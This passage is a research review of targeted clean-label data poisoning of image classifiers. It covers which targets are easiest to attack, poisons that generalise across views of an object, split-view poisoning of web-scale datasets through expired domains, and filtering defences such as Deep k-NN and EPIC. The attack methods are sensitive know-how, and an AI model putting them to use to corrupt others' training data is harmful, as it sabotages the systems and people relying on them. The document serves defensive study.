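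Xu and colleagues screened out 1,135 of 9,000 pairs because a clean model already predicted the poison class. A single clean network could produce at most 1,000 such pairs, one per target, so they must have used several. They mention the screening only for their analysis of two other measures, described below, and not for the comparison of high and low EPA.

Two further experiments avoid the problem by using only targets that clean networks classify correctly. In the first, the victim trained a last layer on a fixed extractor, and the target had to be classified correctly after every clean training run. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 49.8% of attacks on high-EPA targets and 94.7% of those on low-EPA targets. For feature collision, the rates were 1.2% and 28.4%.

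In the second, Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack airplanes, with birds as the poison class, and trained the victims from scratch. They chose lower-EPA airplanes that the clean network still classified as airplanes with a probability above 98% at the end of training. The attack succeeded 90.5% of the time on this group, whose average EPA was 0.9249, and 46.8% of the time on airplanes with an average EPA of 0.9955. An EPA of 0.9249 means that the network misclassified the image in about three of 40 epochs. The attack therefore succeeded almost twice as often on images that the network had misclassified a few times during training, even though it classified them with near certainty by the end.

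This is good evidence that EPA measures something beyond existing misclassification. Xu and colleagues also conclude that the final probability doesn't predict how hard a target is to poison, but their experiment compared only images with probabilities close to 100%, which is too narrow a range to support that conclusion. The 2018 result is weak, but it suggests that low probabilities may help predict this.

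### Targets that stay hard at larger budgets

With a 1% budget, EPA hardly matters for dogs, because almost every dog is easy to move. The difference appears when the attacker has fewer poisons:

| Budget | Poisons | Dogs with high EPA | Dogs with low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

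The percentages fit ten dogs per group, one poison class and eight runs per dog. With only one poison class, the limit of one ninth no longer applies. If clean networks often mistake these low-EPA dogs for that class, part of the 66.2% would occur without an attack. A test with no poisons would show how much. The drop from 98.8% to 66.2% must come from using fewer poisons, but we can't tell how much of the remaining 66.2% is due to the poisons.

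In another test, again with ten targets per group, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker more poisons against the hard targets. The success rate was 63.8% at a 1% budget, 77.5% at 2% and 72.5% at 5%. At 5%, the attacker alters 2,500 images, half of a CIFAR-10 class. The easy targets reached 70% with a budget of only 0.1%. An attacker who can choose among many targets therefore gains more from picking an easy one than from a much larger budget, but one who needs a particular image misclassified may be stuck with a hard target.

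The table also shows that targets with a high EPA are easier to move in some classes than in others. At a 1% budget, the attack moved the most reliably classified dogs in 96% of runs but the most reliably classified airplanes in only 47%.

### Where the prediction fails

For typical images, EPA is a weak guide to the success rate. Xu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two for 200 randomly chosen airplane images. For gradient matching, it was −0.144, which is only just distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size, and EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation in a linear fit. For Bullseye Polytope, it was −0.511, or about 26% of the variation.

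This can fit with the large gap between 47% and 94% because the group comparison covers only 100 of the 1,000 airplanes in the test set and leaves out the middle of the range. The relationship also appears to be far from linear. Among the three cars, lowering EPA from 0.9988 to 0.6775 raised the success rate by 68 percentage points, while lowering it further to 0.0275 added only eight.

A test on VGG-13 networks showed the same pattern. With birds as the poison class, gradient matching succeeded in 22% of runs on high-EPA targets, 78% on medium-EPA targets and 100% on low-EPA targets. For another poison class, the rates were 9%, 97% and 100%. High EPA seems to identify a small group of images that networks learn almost immediately and that resist the attack. EPA is of little use for predicting results on the remaining targets, since gradient matching moves most of them.

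On Tiny ImageNet, targets with high EPA were easier to poison than those with low EPA, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attacked images of one class at a budget of 0.05%, using two poison classes. For the two poison classes, gradient matching succeeded in 66% and 78% of runs on high-EPA targets, but in only 25% and 53% on low-EPA targets. They attribute this to underfitting. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so a network's predictions fluctuate during training, which makes EPA noisy.

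That may be right, but the experiment is small. All the success rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests four images per group and eight runs each, so a few unusual images could have reversed the order. Until someone tests more targets, the evidence for EPA as a predictor comes from CIFAR-10.

### Poisoning distance and a lower bound on the budget

EPA has the same value for every poison class, although it may be easier to make a network misclassify an airplane as a bird than as a frog. Xu and colleagues therefore propose two measures that take the poison class into account. Both use the weights $\theta_c$ of a clean network and the adversarial gradient $a$, which is the gradient of the target's loss when the target is labelled as the poison class.

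The *poisoning distance* is the smallest step along this gradient that changes the target's class to the poison class:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{the network with weights } \theta_c-\eta\, a \text{ assigns } x_t \text{ to } y_p\}.$$

A binary search over step sizes finds δ without any poisons or training runs. The calculation took 1.3 seconds for one target and all nine poison classes. Someone who has only downloaded a network's weights can compute δ, whereas EPA requires the training data and several training runs.

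For example, suppose the frog score equals the first of the two features from before, so that positive scores mean "frog". The target at (−1, 2) has a score of −1, which the usual conversion of scores into probabilities turns into a 27% probability of being a frog. A step of size η adds 0.73η × (−1, 2) to the two weights, which raises the target's score by 0.73η × 5. The score reaches zero at η = 0.27, which is the poisoning distance.

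A second target at (−3, 2) is three times as far from the boundary, but its poisoning distance is only 0.24. Its gradient is longer, so a smaller multiple of it is enough. The weights still move farther for the second target, by 0.83 compared with 0.45 for the first. Despite its name, δ is a step size, so it can rank two targets in the wrong order if their gradients differ in length. This should matter less when comparing poison classes for the same target, because the target's features stay the same.

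The second measure, τ, is a lower bound on the number of poisons, relative to the number of clean images, that could make training settle at the altered weights $\theta_p=\theta_c-\delta a$. It rests on earlier work by Lu, Kamath and Yu. Training can settle at $\theta_p$ only if the gradients of the clean images and the poisons cancel there. Write $\bar g$ for the average gradient of the clean images at $\theta_p$, and $r$ for the number of poisons divided by the number of clean images. Taking the inner product with $\theta_p$ gives

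$$\langle\theta_p,\bar g\rangle = -\,r\,\langle\theta_p,\bar g_{\text{poison}}\rangle .$$

For a linear last layer, there is a limit to how much one image can contribute on the right. If the network already fits the image confidently, its gradient is almost zero. If the network is unsure, the scores for the different classes lie close together, which also keeps the product small. The largest possible contribution lies in between and equals $W((C-1)/e)$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $W$ is Lambert's function, the inverse of $u\mapsto u e^u$. It follows that

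$$r\ \geq\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\bar g\rangle}{W((C-1)/e)},\,0\right\}.$$

With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.10. If the inner product is 0.0026, then τ is 0.0024, or about 120 poisons on CIFAR-10.

The bound applies only to these altered weights. Many other sets of weights also misclassify the target, and some may be reachable with fewer poisons. The derivation also allows any images and labels, so a clean-label attack may need many more than τ poisons. A defender therefore can't treat τ as a safe number of poisons. Xu and colleagues use τ only to compare poison classes.

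Both δ and τ do moderately well at ranking poison classes by difficulty. Xu and colleagues compared the hardest and the easiest poison class for each of the ten true classes. For airplanes, the success rate was 57% with the hardest class and 74% with the easiest, and the average δ was 0.119 and 0.105 respectively. δ ranked the two poison classes correctly for every true class except cats and horses, and τ for every true class except dogs and horses. Random guessing would get at least eight of the ten right about 5% of the time. Individual values of δ also overlapped a lot between the two poison classes. For airplanes, their standard deviation was 0.03 to 0.04, more than twice the difference between the averages. Even so, within groups of targets with similar EPA, ranking by δ or τ separated easy targets from hard ones better than ranking by EPA did.

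Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders give low-EPA images extra protection, such as manual inspection or guarantees for individual predictions. Because defenders often don't know the true class of a new image, the researchers also try replacing the share of correct answers with the share of the most common answer, but this correlates even more weakly with attack success, at −0.095 for gradient matching. They also advise anyone testing an attack to report its success on the hardest targets, and acknowledge that attackers could use the same measures to find easy ones.

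### Several views of one object

So far, the target has always been one exact image that the attacker had when computing the poisons. This is unrealistic in the luggage example, because a scanner will hardly ever record the suitcase at the same angle as in the attacker's picture. If the poisons affect only how that picture is classified, the attack won't work when the real suitcase is scanned.

Aghakhani and colleagues adapted Bullseye Polytope to this problem by centring the poisons on the average features of several views of the same object. This average is the point in feature space with the smallest total squared distance to the known views. A new view has a good chance of being assigned to the poison class if its features also lie near this point. But if the front and side of an object have very different features, the average may be close to neither.

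The experiment used photographs of cars on a turntable, taken every three to four degrees and shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images. It included only the 14 cars that clean networks recognised from over 90% of angles, and used frogs as the poison class because those networks mostly mistook the cars for ships. When the victim kept the feature extractor fixed, the attack with five poisons and ε = 25.5 succeeded on 49.56% of views that the attacker had not used. This was over 16 percentage points more than with a single known view, and five evenly spaced views were enough for a gain of that size. When the victim fine-tuned all layers, extra views added about 12 points. Neither gain required more poisons.

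### Matching the length of the gradient

In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem for victim models trained from scratch. They first ran ordinary gradient matching with one known view of a car. The poisons seldom worked except on views from a similar angle.

In a further experiment, the attacker had ten views of each car and matched the poisons to their average adversarial gradient. Randomly shifting and mirroring the known views weakened the attack, so such changes are no substitute for real photographs from other angles.

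Their main change concerns the attacker's loss. Ordinary gradient matching compares only the directions of the two gradients. But correctly labelled images usually have short gradients on a trained surrogate, because the network already fits them, while a mislabelled target has a long one. Write $a$ for the average adversarial gradient and $s$ for the average gradient of the poisons. At a given angle between the two, a small training step along $s$ lowers the adversarial loss roughly in proportion to the length of $s$, so poisons with a gradient four times as long have four times the effect. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the old loss by the squared distance between the gradients:

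$$\|s-a\|^2\,\Big(1-\frac{\langle a,s\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|s\|}\Big).$$

Suppose $a$ has length 10 and the cosine is 0.8. The old loss is 0.2 whatever the length of $s$. The new loss falls from 17 to 10.4 when the length of $s$ increases from 1 to 4, so the attacker has a reason to make the poisons' gradients longer.

By Chen and colleagues' own first-order argument, longer gradients help less with views the attacker has not seen than their paper suggests. If $s$ gets longer but keeps its direction, the loss falls faster on every view where it was already falling and rises faster on every view where it was rising. The extra length can therefore push a view over the boundary only if its loss was already falling.

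The attack also retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while computing the poisons. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 1% and ε was 16. The last row of the table is for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the budget was 0.5% and ε was 8. All victims had the same architecture as the surrogate, and the success rates are for views that the attacker did not have.

| Victim | Direction only | Squared distance only | Product of both |
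|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30.4% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| VGG11 | 75.2% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 48.4% | 16.5% | 56.2% |

Existing errors play almost no role here. Without poisoning, the clean networks assigned at most 1.1% of the views to the poison class.

Chen and colleagues report that the new loss beats the old one by an average of 19.49 percentage points across four networks on CIFAR-10. The small network accounts for most of that advantage, and without it the average is about 11 points. Across all four networks, the new loss beats the squared distance alone, which Geiping and colleagues had already tried, by an average of only about six points. The squared distance did much worse on the ImageNet subset, though, so the new loss is the safer choice.

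The new loss also helps when the target is a single exact image. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' from-scratch test at ε = 8, with one ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it raised the average success rate over three victim architectures from 29.67% to 38%. Retraining the surrogate made the attack less successful in this test, and Chen and colleagues don't know why.

### New backgrounds, other individuals and remaining failures

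The turntable photographs vary mostly in angle. To vary background and lighting as well, Chen and colleagues photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard in two scenes. The attacker received ten pictures of each object from each scene, and the victim models were ResNet-18s trained on the ImageNet subset. On the remaining pictures, the attack succeeded 54.92% of the time, compared with 0% without poisoning. In a single trial on the full ImageNet, the success rate was 100%.

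But the test pictures were taken in the same two scenes as the attacker's, so the attacker had already seen each background and its lighting. The experiment shows that the effect extends to new pictures of an object in familiar surroundings, but it is unknown whether the effect would hold in a different scene.

The effect can also extend beyond one object. Using 20 photographs of a bird species, the attacker made a ResNet-18 classify other photographs of that species as the poison class 71% of the time. In the experiments with cars, the ResNet-18's accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 92.15% to 91.99%, a net loss of 16 correctly classified images out of 10,000. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of these were other cars.

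The attack succeeds less often when only the attacker or only the victim uses data augmentation. On a ResNet-18, the success rate fell from 90% to 34% when the attacker prepared the poisons for augmentation and the victim used none. It was 63% when only the victim used augmentation. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training procedure therefore does better to prepare the poisons without augmentation.

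Success rates can fall even further when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. Poisons made with a ResNet-18 succeeded on 41% of views with a MobileNet-V2, 17% with a VGG11 and 10% with LeViT-384, a network that uses the attention layers of transformers. Poisons made with a VGG11 transferred much better, succeeding on 80% of views with a ResNet-18, 74% with a MobileNet-V2, 61% with LeViT-384 and 41% with a small version of Swin V2, a more recent vision transformer. The attack can therefore work on transformers, but it needs a suitable surrogate.

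Simple image processing had the largest effect. When the victim saved its training images as compressed JPEG files, the attack's success rate dropped from 90.13% to 0.07%, and the network's accuracy dropped by about eight percentage points. Storing each colour value with fewer bits reduced the success rate to 2.48% and accuracy by less than three points. Blurring the images slightly had almost no effect on the success rate or accuracy. Chen and colleagues' attacker had not prepared for any of these steps, so the tests don't show how well poisons designed to survive compression would work.

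## Getting poisoned images into real training data

In the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves. Outside the laboratory, the victim has to collect the altered images, label them as the poison class and keep them after any filtering. The alterations must survive any resizing and compression. The attacker needs a picture of the target before computing the poisons, and the victim must then train a model on the data and use it to classify the target. Published success rates apply only if all of this happens.

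The attack can succeed even if some of the poisons never reach the training set. If an attacker plants 500 images, the victim collects half of them, and a filter removes half of those, 125 remain. In Xu and colleagues' tests with dogs on CIFAR-10, 125 poisons succeeded in more than half of the runs, even on hard targets.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied whether an outsider could get images into a large dataset. LAION-400M, for example, is an index of about 400 million image web addresses, each paired with a caption. Its maintainers don't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on it downloads the images from the original websites, possibly years later.

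The index fixes the caption, but the image is whatever the website serves on the day of the download. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the registration lapses and anyone can take it over. The new owner then chooses the image that every later download receives, although the maintainers checked the quality of only the original image. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*.

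They looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 to see which had expired, and estimated the cost of buying them from July 2023 prices. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset (about 75,000 images). The table gives the shares and numbers of images for a budget of $1,000.

| Dataset | Text attached to each image | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Number of images |
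|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Caption | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | Caption | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | Caption | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | Person's name | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | Person's name | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but even a new one can have some. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some of its domains had already expired when it came out in August 2022.

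The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged requests for a year, without serving any images. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. By this strict measure, LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month and Conceptual Captions 3M at least 29. In total, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

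The remedy is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anything in the file changes. The maintainer publishes a hash of every image, and the download program discards images that don't match. After Carlini and colleagues notified them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download program that had made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

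The hash check discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their 2018 hashes. A user who requires a match therefore loses two thirds of the dataset. The check is also optional. FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular programs for downloading it checked them. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared came without image hashes.

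Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Even with hashes, an attacker can publish altered images before the maintainer compiles the index, and the hashes will then match the altered versions. But this attacker can't be sure the maintainer will collect the images.

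### Why control of 40,000 images is not enough

When Geiping and colleagues attacked ImageNet with a budget of 0.05%, they needed about 640 of its roughly 1.28 million images. The 40,000 image addresses in LAION-400M are more than 60 times as many, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. All 640 poisons belonged to one class and carried its label, whereas the attacker can't change the captions the index recorded for the 40,000 addresses. A clean-label attack with frogs as the poison class could use only the addresses whose captions mention frogs.

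The victim also decides which images to use. A developer who draws 1.28 million images at random from LAION-400M should expect 128 from the attacker's domains, across all subjects. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest datasets in full and mostly use smaller subsets. The attacker does not control that selection, or the architecture and training procedure, which can greatly change the success rate.

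Carlini and colleagues tested a complete attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, but it wasn't clean-label. They chose ten words, such as "apple". For each word, they took 1,000 entries whose captions contained it and replaced all 1,000 images with a single picture of something else, using a different picture for each word. They then trained a CLIP model on the result, and it assigned the picture to the chosen class in six of the ten cases. Each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset, but anyone comparing the picture with its captions would have seen that they didn't match.

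An attacker who can get poisoned images into a dataset of 400 million has little reason to compute clean-label poisons. The main advantage of these poisons is that they pass human inspection, and nobody inspects that many images one by one. Clean-label poisoning makes more sense against smaller collections that people label or check. The face collections in the table come closest, since every image is labelled with one person's name. Even so, controlling 600 FaceScrub images could be of little use if they are spread over many people.

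Automatic filters are another obstacle, but there is little evidence on how many poisons they would remove in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and say it is unknown which quality checks companies apply to public data. In split-view poisoning, the image changes after the dataset maintainer has filtered it, so only checks by the downloader can catch it.

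### Resizing and compression

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker computes the poison at its final size of 32 by 32 pixels. Photographs on websites are usually much larger, and the victim shrinks them before training. A simple way to halve an image's width and height is to replace each block of four pixels with their average. Changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 to the four values then cancel out, while a change of +8 to all four is fully preserved. An attacker can include resizing in the computation, as with shifts and crops, but has to guess the final size and resizing method.

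JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones, so a faint, fine-grained alteration can disappear. This probably explains why JPEG compression almost completely stopped Chen and colleagues' attack, which was not designed to withstand it.

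The 2020 tests on Google's training service are weak evidence in the other direction. Some attacks succeeded even though the attackers didn't know how the service processed the images. However, Geiping and colleagues used ε = 32. Carlini and colleagues' test doesn't help with this question because they replaced whole pictures, and a picture of a different object still shows that object after compression.

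The hash results from Conceptual Captions 3M suggest that websites often alter images. Of the 2.9 million images still online, 1.8 million no longer matched the original file. Re-encoding, cropping, resizing or uploading a sharper version can all cause a mismatch. Attackers who post poisons on someone else's website therefore can't rely on it to keep the exact pixels. Attackers who own the domain avoid this problem, but the victim still processes the images.

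### Timing and the choice of target

The attacker must have the target before the victim collects the data, and may have to wait a long time for the victim to do so. People were still downloading LAION-400M, released in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues monitored it in 2022 and 2023. The delay matters little if the attacker plans to submit a stored image unchanged. It matters more if a camera will take the picture later, although attacks computed from several views of an object can also work on new views.

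The victim must also train on the new data. A company that downloaded its images before the attack, or keeps using an old model, is unaffected. Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey gives no figures on how often companies retrain their models, so we can't use it to estimate how long an attacker would typically have to wait.

The attacker also cannot always check whether the attack worked. In the survey, 39.5% of participants said that outsiders could submit inputs to their model, while 48.1% said that outsiders could not. Without such access, the attacker may learn the result only when the target reaches the deployed system.

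### How many companies an attacker could reach

Of the 271 participants, 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack requires.

But a closed training set can contain images from open sources. Among participants whose training data was closed, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and for about 17% public data made up more than half of the training set. An attacker could reach the companies that use public data by altering it at its source.

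Grosse and colleagues criticise poisoning research for assuming that attackers have too much access. Of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed even more. This criticism applies less to targeted clean-label attacks, which typically poison 1% of the training data or less, although that can still be a large share of one class.

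Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others. This helps an attacker if the model is public and the company trains only its last layer, but the survey doesn't separate that case from fine-tuning all layers. The survey also covered every kind of data, not only images. About 53% of participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, fewer than a CIFAR-10 image has, so the figures describe industrial AI in general better than image classification.

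### Reported incidents

Cinà and colleagues mention two real cases of poisoning. In one, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to make offensive statements. In the other, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to influence Google's image search. Tay was not an image classifier, the oven pictures had false labels, and anyone could see the effects of both attacks.

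An earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Two described poisoning. One wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other reported that workers who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data, which is poisoning through labels.

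Commercial polls give much higher numbers. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26% of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK said that data poisoning had affected their organisation. IO, the compliance-software company behind the poll, uses a broad definition that includes backdoors, sabotaged performance and manipulated results. The answers are self-reported, and an attack whose only symptom is one wrong answer is among the least likely to be included, so the poll provides almost no information about clean-label attacks.

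Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of split-view poisoning by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The one match in Conceptual Captions 3M was a domain reseller that served advertisements in place of the images. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less sensitive because they no longer had the original files. They instead compared CLIP features and ignored images that were still at least 99% similar, so they might have missed subtle alterations. They examined a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images.

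None of these sources reports a clean-label targeted attack on a deployed image classifier. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful one would look to the victim like an ordinary mistake on a single image. Some practitioners in the 2022 survey couldn't tell whether errors in their own systems were deliberate. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers judged them uninformative and dropped the question.

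Estimates of how common these attacks are depend heavily on how many victims would notice. For a rough calculation, suppose that none of the 139 practitioners in 2022 had seen a targeted clean-label attack, and that they were a random sample. If all of them would have noticed an attack, the true share of practitioners attacked would probably be below about 2%. If only one in ten would have noticed, a share of 21% would still be compatible with their answers.

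There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. They require expertise and a specific target, and an attacker can often use something simpler, such as false labels or an altered test image. In the 2022 survey, the most common reason for considering poisoning irrelevant was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. Other respondents doubted that anyone had a motive, or relied on people checking the data, which is poor protection against images designed to look normal. More recent surveys don't settle whether the attacks are rare. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that its industry sample is too small to generalise from.

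### Official guidance

The main US reference is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), which provides a taxonomy and glossary of attacks and countermeasures, meant as a common language for later standards and practice guides. In Europe, Article 15 of the EU AI Act names data poisoning and calls for measures against it "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification important because companies differ widely in who can access their data and models.

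Cinà and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures alongside specialised defences. Only trusted people should be able to change or approve training data. Collecting data at random times and from random places makes it harder for an attacker to plant images where the victim will find them. A log of who supplied and changed each image lets the victim trace poisons to their source, provided someone notices the error on the target and suspects an attack.

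## Defences that filter the data or change the training

A victim who trains on images from outsiders usually doesn't know whether any of them are poisons, or which test image is the target. The victim can remove suspicious images, or train in a way that gives poisons less effect. Both can lower accuracy, because filtering also discards clean images and changing the training makes the network learn less from them. A defence may also fail against attackers who know about it and compute their poisons to get around it, so the most informative tests use attackers who know the defence.

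### Comparing each image with its neighbours

A poison made by feature collision might have the features of an airplane but the label "frog". *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced a filter, Deep k-NN, that looks for this mismatch. The victim computes the features of every training image and finds the k images whose features are closest to each one's. If an image's label differs from the most common label among these neighbours, the victim leaves it out of training.

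The value of k needs to be large enough that a poison's neighbours are not mostly other poisons. Suppose five poisons labelled "frog" lie close together around the target. With k = 3, a poison's neighbours may all be other poisons, so its label matches theirs and the victim keeps it. With k = 10, at most four neighbours can be poisons. If the other six are clean airplanes, the majority label is "airplane" and the victim removes the poison. In general, a k of more than twice the number of poisons is enough, as long as the clean images nearby belong to the target's class.

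The victim doesn't know the number of poisons, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the number of images per class. With a much larger k, the neighbours of a clean airplane image include many images from other classes, and the filter starts to remove clean data. The filter can also fail if the target's class is rare, because there are too few airplanes to outnumber the poisons. In their tests, they fixed this by copying images from the rare classes until all classes were the same size.

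With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons from CIFAR-10 and only 0.6% of the clean images. Against Convex Polytope, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards.

These tests favoured the defender. The extractor was trained only on clean data, which a victim with an untrusted dataset may not have. The attacks also made large changes to the images. Peri and colleagues overlaid the target on the feature-collision poisons, as in the 2018 attack, and took their Convex Polytope setup from Zhu and colleagues, who used ε = 25.5. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, so some could have failed by chance when the model was retrained. Removing a random 10% of the images stopped a third of the Convex Polytope attacks.

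### Poisons that stay among their own class

Deep k-NN is much less effective against gradient matching, which doesn't need the poison's final features to match the target's. When the victim trains from scratch, the model also learns from the poisons, which are labelled "frog", so their features can end up like those of ordinary frogs. Their labels then match those of their neighbours, which are also frogs.

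In 2020, Geiping and colleagues tested a related filter that removes outliers in feature space. With a poison budget of 4%, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the poison class were poisons. When the filter removed 500 images, 248 of them were poisons, compared with 200 for random removal. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisons, compared with 400. Over 1,500 poisons remained in either case. The filter performed close to random removal, but a filter that looks for unusual images is at a disadvantage when 40% of a class is poisoned.

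*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested Deep k-NN at the more usual budget of 1%, with ε = 8. Gradient matching succeeded on 25 of 100 poisoned datasets without a defence and on 21 with Deep k-NN, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter increased the total time from 15 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

Bullseye Polytope can also get past the Deep k-NN filter, although it attacks a fixed feature extractor. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) found that, with a 1% poisoning budget and ε = 16, the attack succeeded in 75% of 20 trials with the filter, compared with 100% without it. The poisons surround the target in feature space without having to coincide with it, so some can stay close to their own class.

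Neither attack was designed to evade Deep k-NN, and Peri and colleagues didn't test an attack that was. An attacker who knows how a filter measures suspicion can add that measure to the attack's loss and minimise both. Geiping and colleagues made this point about filters in general in 2021, citing earlier attacks that defeated filters this way.

Two other filters did better against Bullseye Polytope in the same 2021 test. *Activation clustering* divides the features of each class into two groups and discards the smaller one. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and discards the images furthest out along it. Both reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% and hardly affected accuracy. When 500 poisons are arranged around one target, they form a distinct group that such methods can find. However, the test gave the filters the exact number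 of poisons, which a real victim wouldn't know.

### Dropping images with isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues' own defence, EPIC, compares gradients instead of features. It relies on their observation that most gradient-matching poisons contribute little to the attack. When the network was trained from scratch, they found that the smallest set of poisons that could succeed by itself was about 8% of the total, or 40 out of 500. With a fixed extractor, it was about 90%. They attribute the difference to the number of values the attacker has to match. The gradient of a whole network has millions of entries, and only some base images can come close to it within the pixel bound.

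During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of other frogs and towards the target's gradient under the wrong label. Because the poisons start from different pictures, they take different paths and also become isolated from each other. EPIC removes isolated images as follows:

1. The victim trains on all images for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For each image, the victim computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the last layer. On a ResNet-18, this has 512 entries, so it is much cheaper to compare than the gradient for all the weights.
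3. In each class, the victim picks a set of representative images, called *medoids*, so that every image has a gradient close to that of at least one medoid.
4. The victim assigns every image to its closest medoid and drops each medoid that has no image besides itself.
5. Training continues on the remaining images, and the victim repeats steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of image $i$ and $S$ is the set of medoids, step 3 tries to minimise

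$$\sum_i \min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\| .$$

An isolated image adds a large term to this sum unless it is itself a medoid, so it tends to be chosen as one. Step 4 then removes it because no other image is close to it. A clean frog image whose gradient resembles those of many other frog images usually stays.

In Yang and colleagues' tests with 200 epochs and ε = 8, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3% and accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5% when 10% of the images served as medoids. With 30% as medoids, the success rate was 0.7% and accuracy was 87.1%. Against Bullseye Polytope on a fixed extractor, success fell from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. Training took 10 to 32 minutes longer than the usual 78, because dropping images saved much of the time spent finding them. Yang and colleagues also prove that the training loss falls much as it would on the full dataset, but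 this doesn't guarantee that the target keeps its correct label.

In 2026, Han and colleagues retested EPIC and found that it discarded far more data than Yang and colleagues had suggested. Against gradient matching at ε = 8, it removed 19,405 of 50,000 images, but only 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have removed about 194 poisons, so EPIC kept a larger share of the poisons than of the clean images.

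This doesn't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues' explanation. They expect ineffective poisons to form large groups with similar gradients, which EPIC keeps, so the 58 poisons it removed could include the few effective ones. The fall in the attack's success rate from 75% to 10% is consistent with that. But Han and colleagues didn't identify the effective poisons, and removing almost 40% of the training images could have affected the attack in other ways.

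The results on Tiny ImageNet also disagree. Yang and colleagues found that EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's successes from four in ten trials to none. Han and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in six of 20 trials both with and without EPIC, which discarded about 40,000 of the 100,000 images.

Yang and colleagues discuss how an attacker might evade EPIC but didn't test it. Effective poisons whose gradients stayed similar throughout training would form a group, which would protect them from EPIC. They expect such poisons to take a lot of computation to make and perhaps to be weaker, and they think a better choice of base images is worth investigating.

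### Searching for images that resemble known poisons

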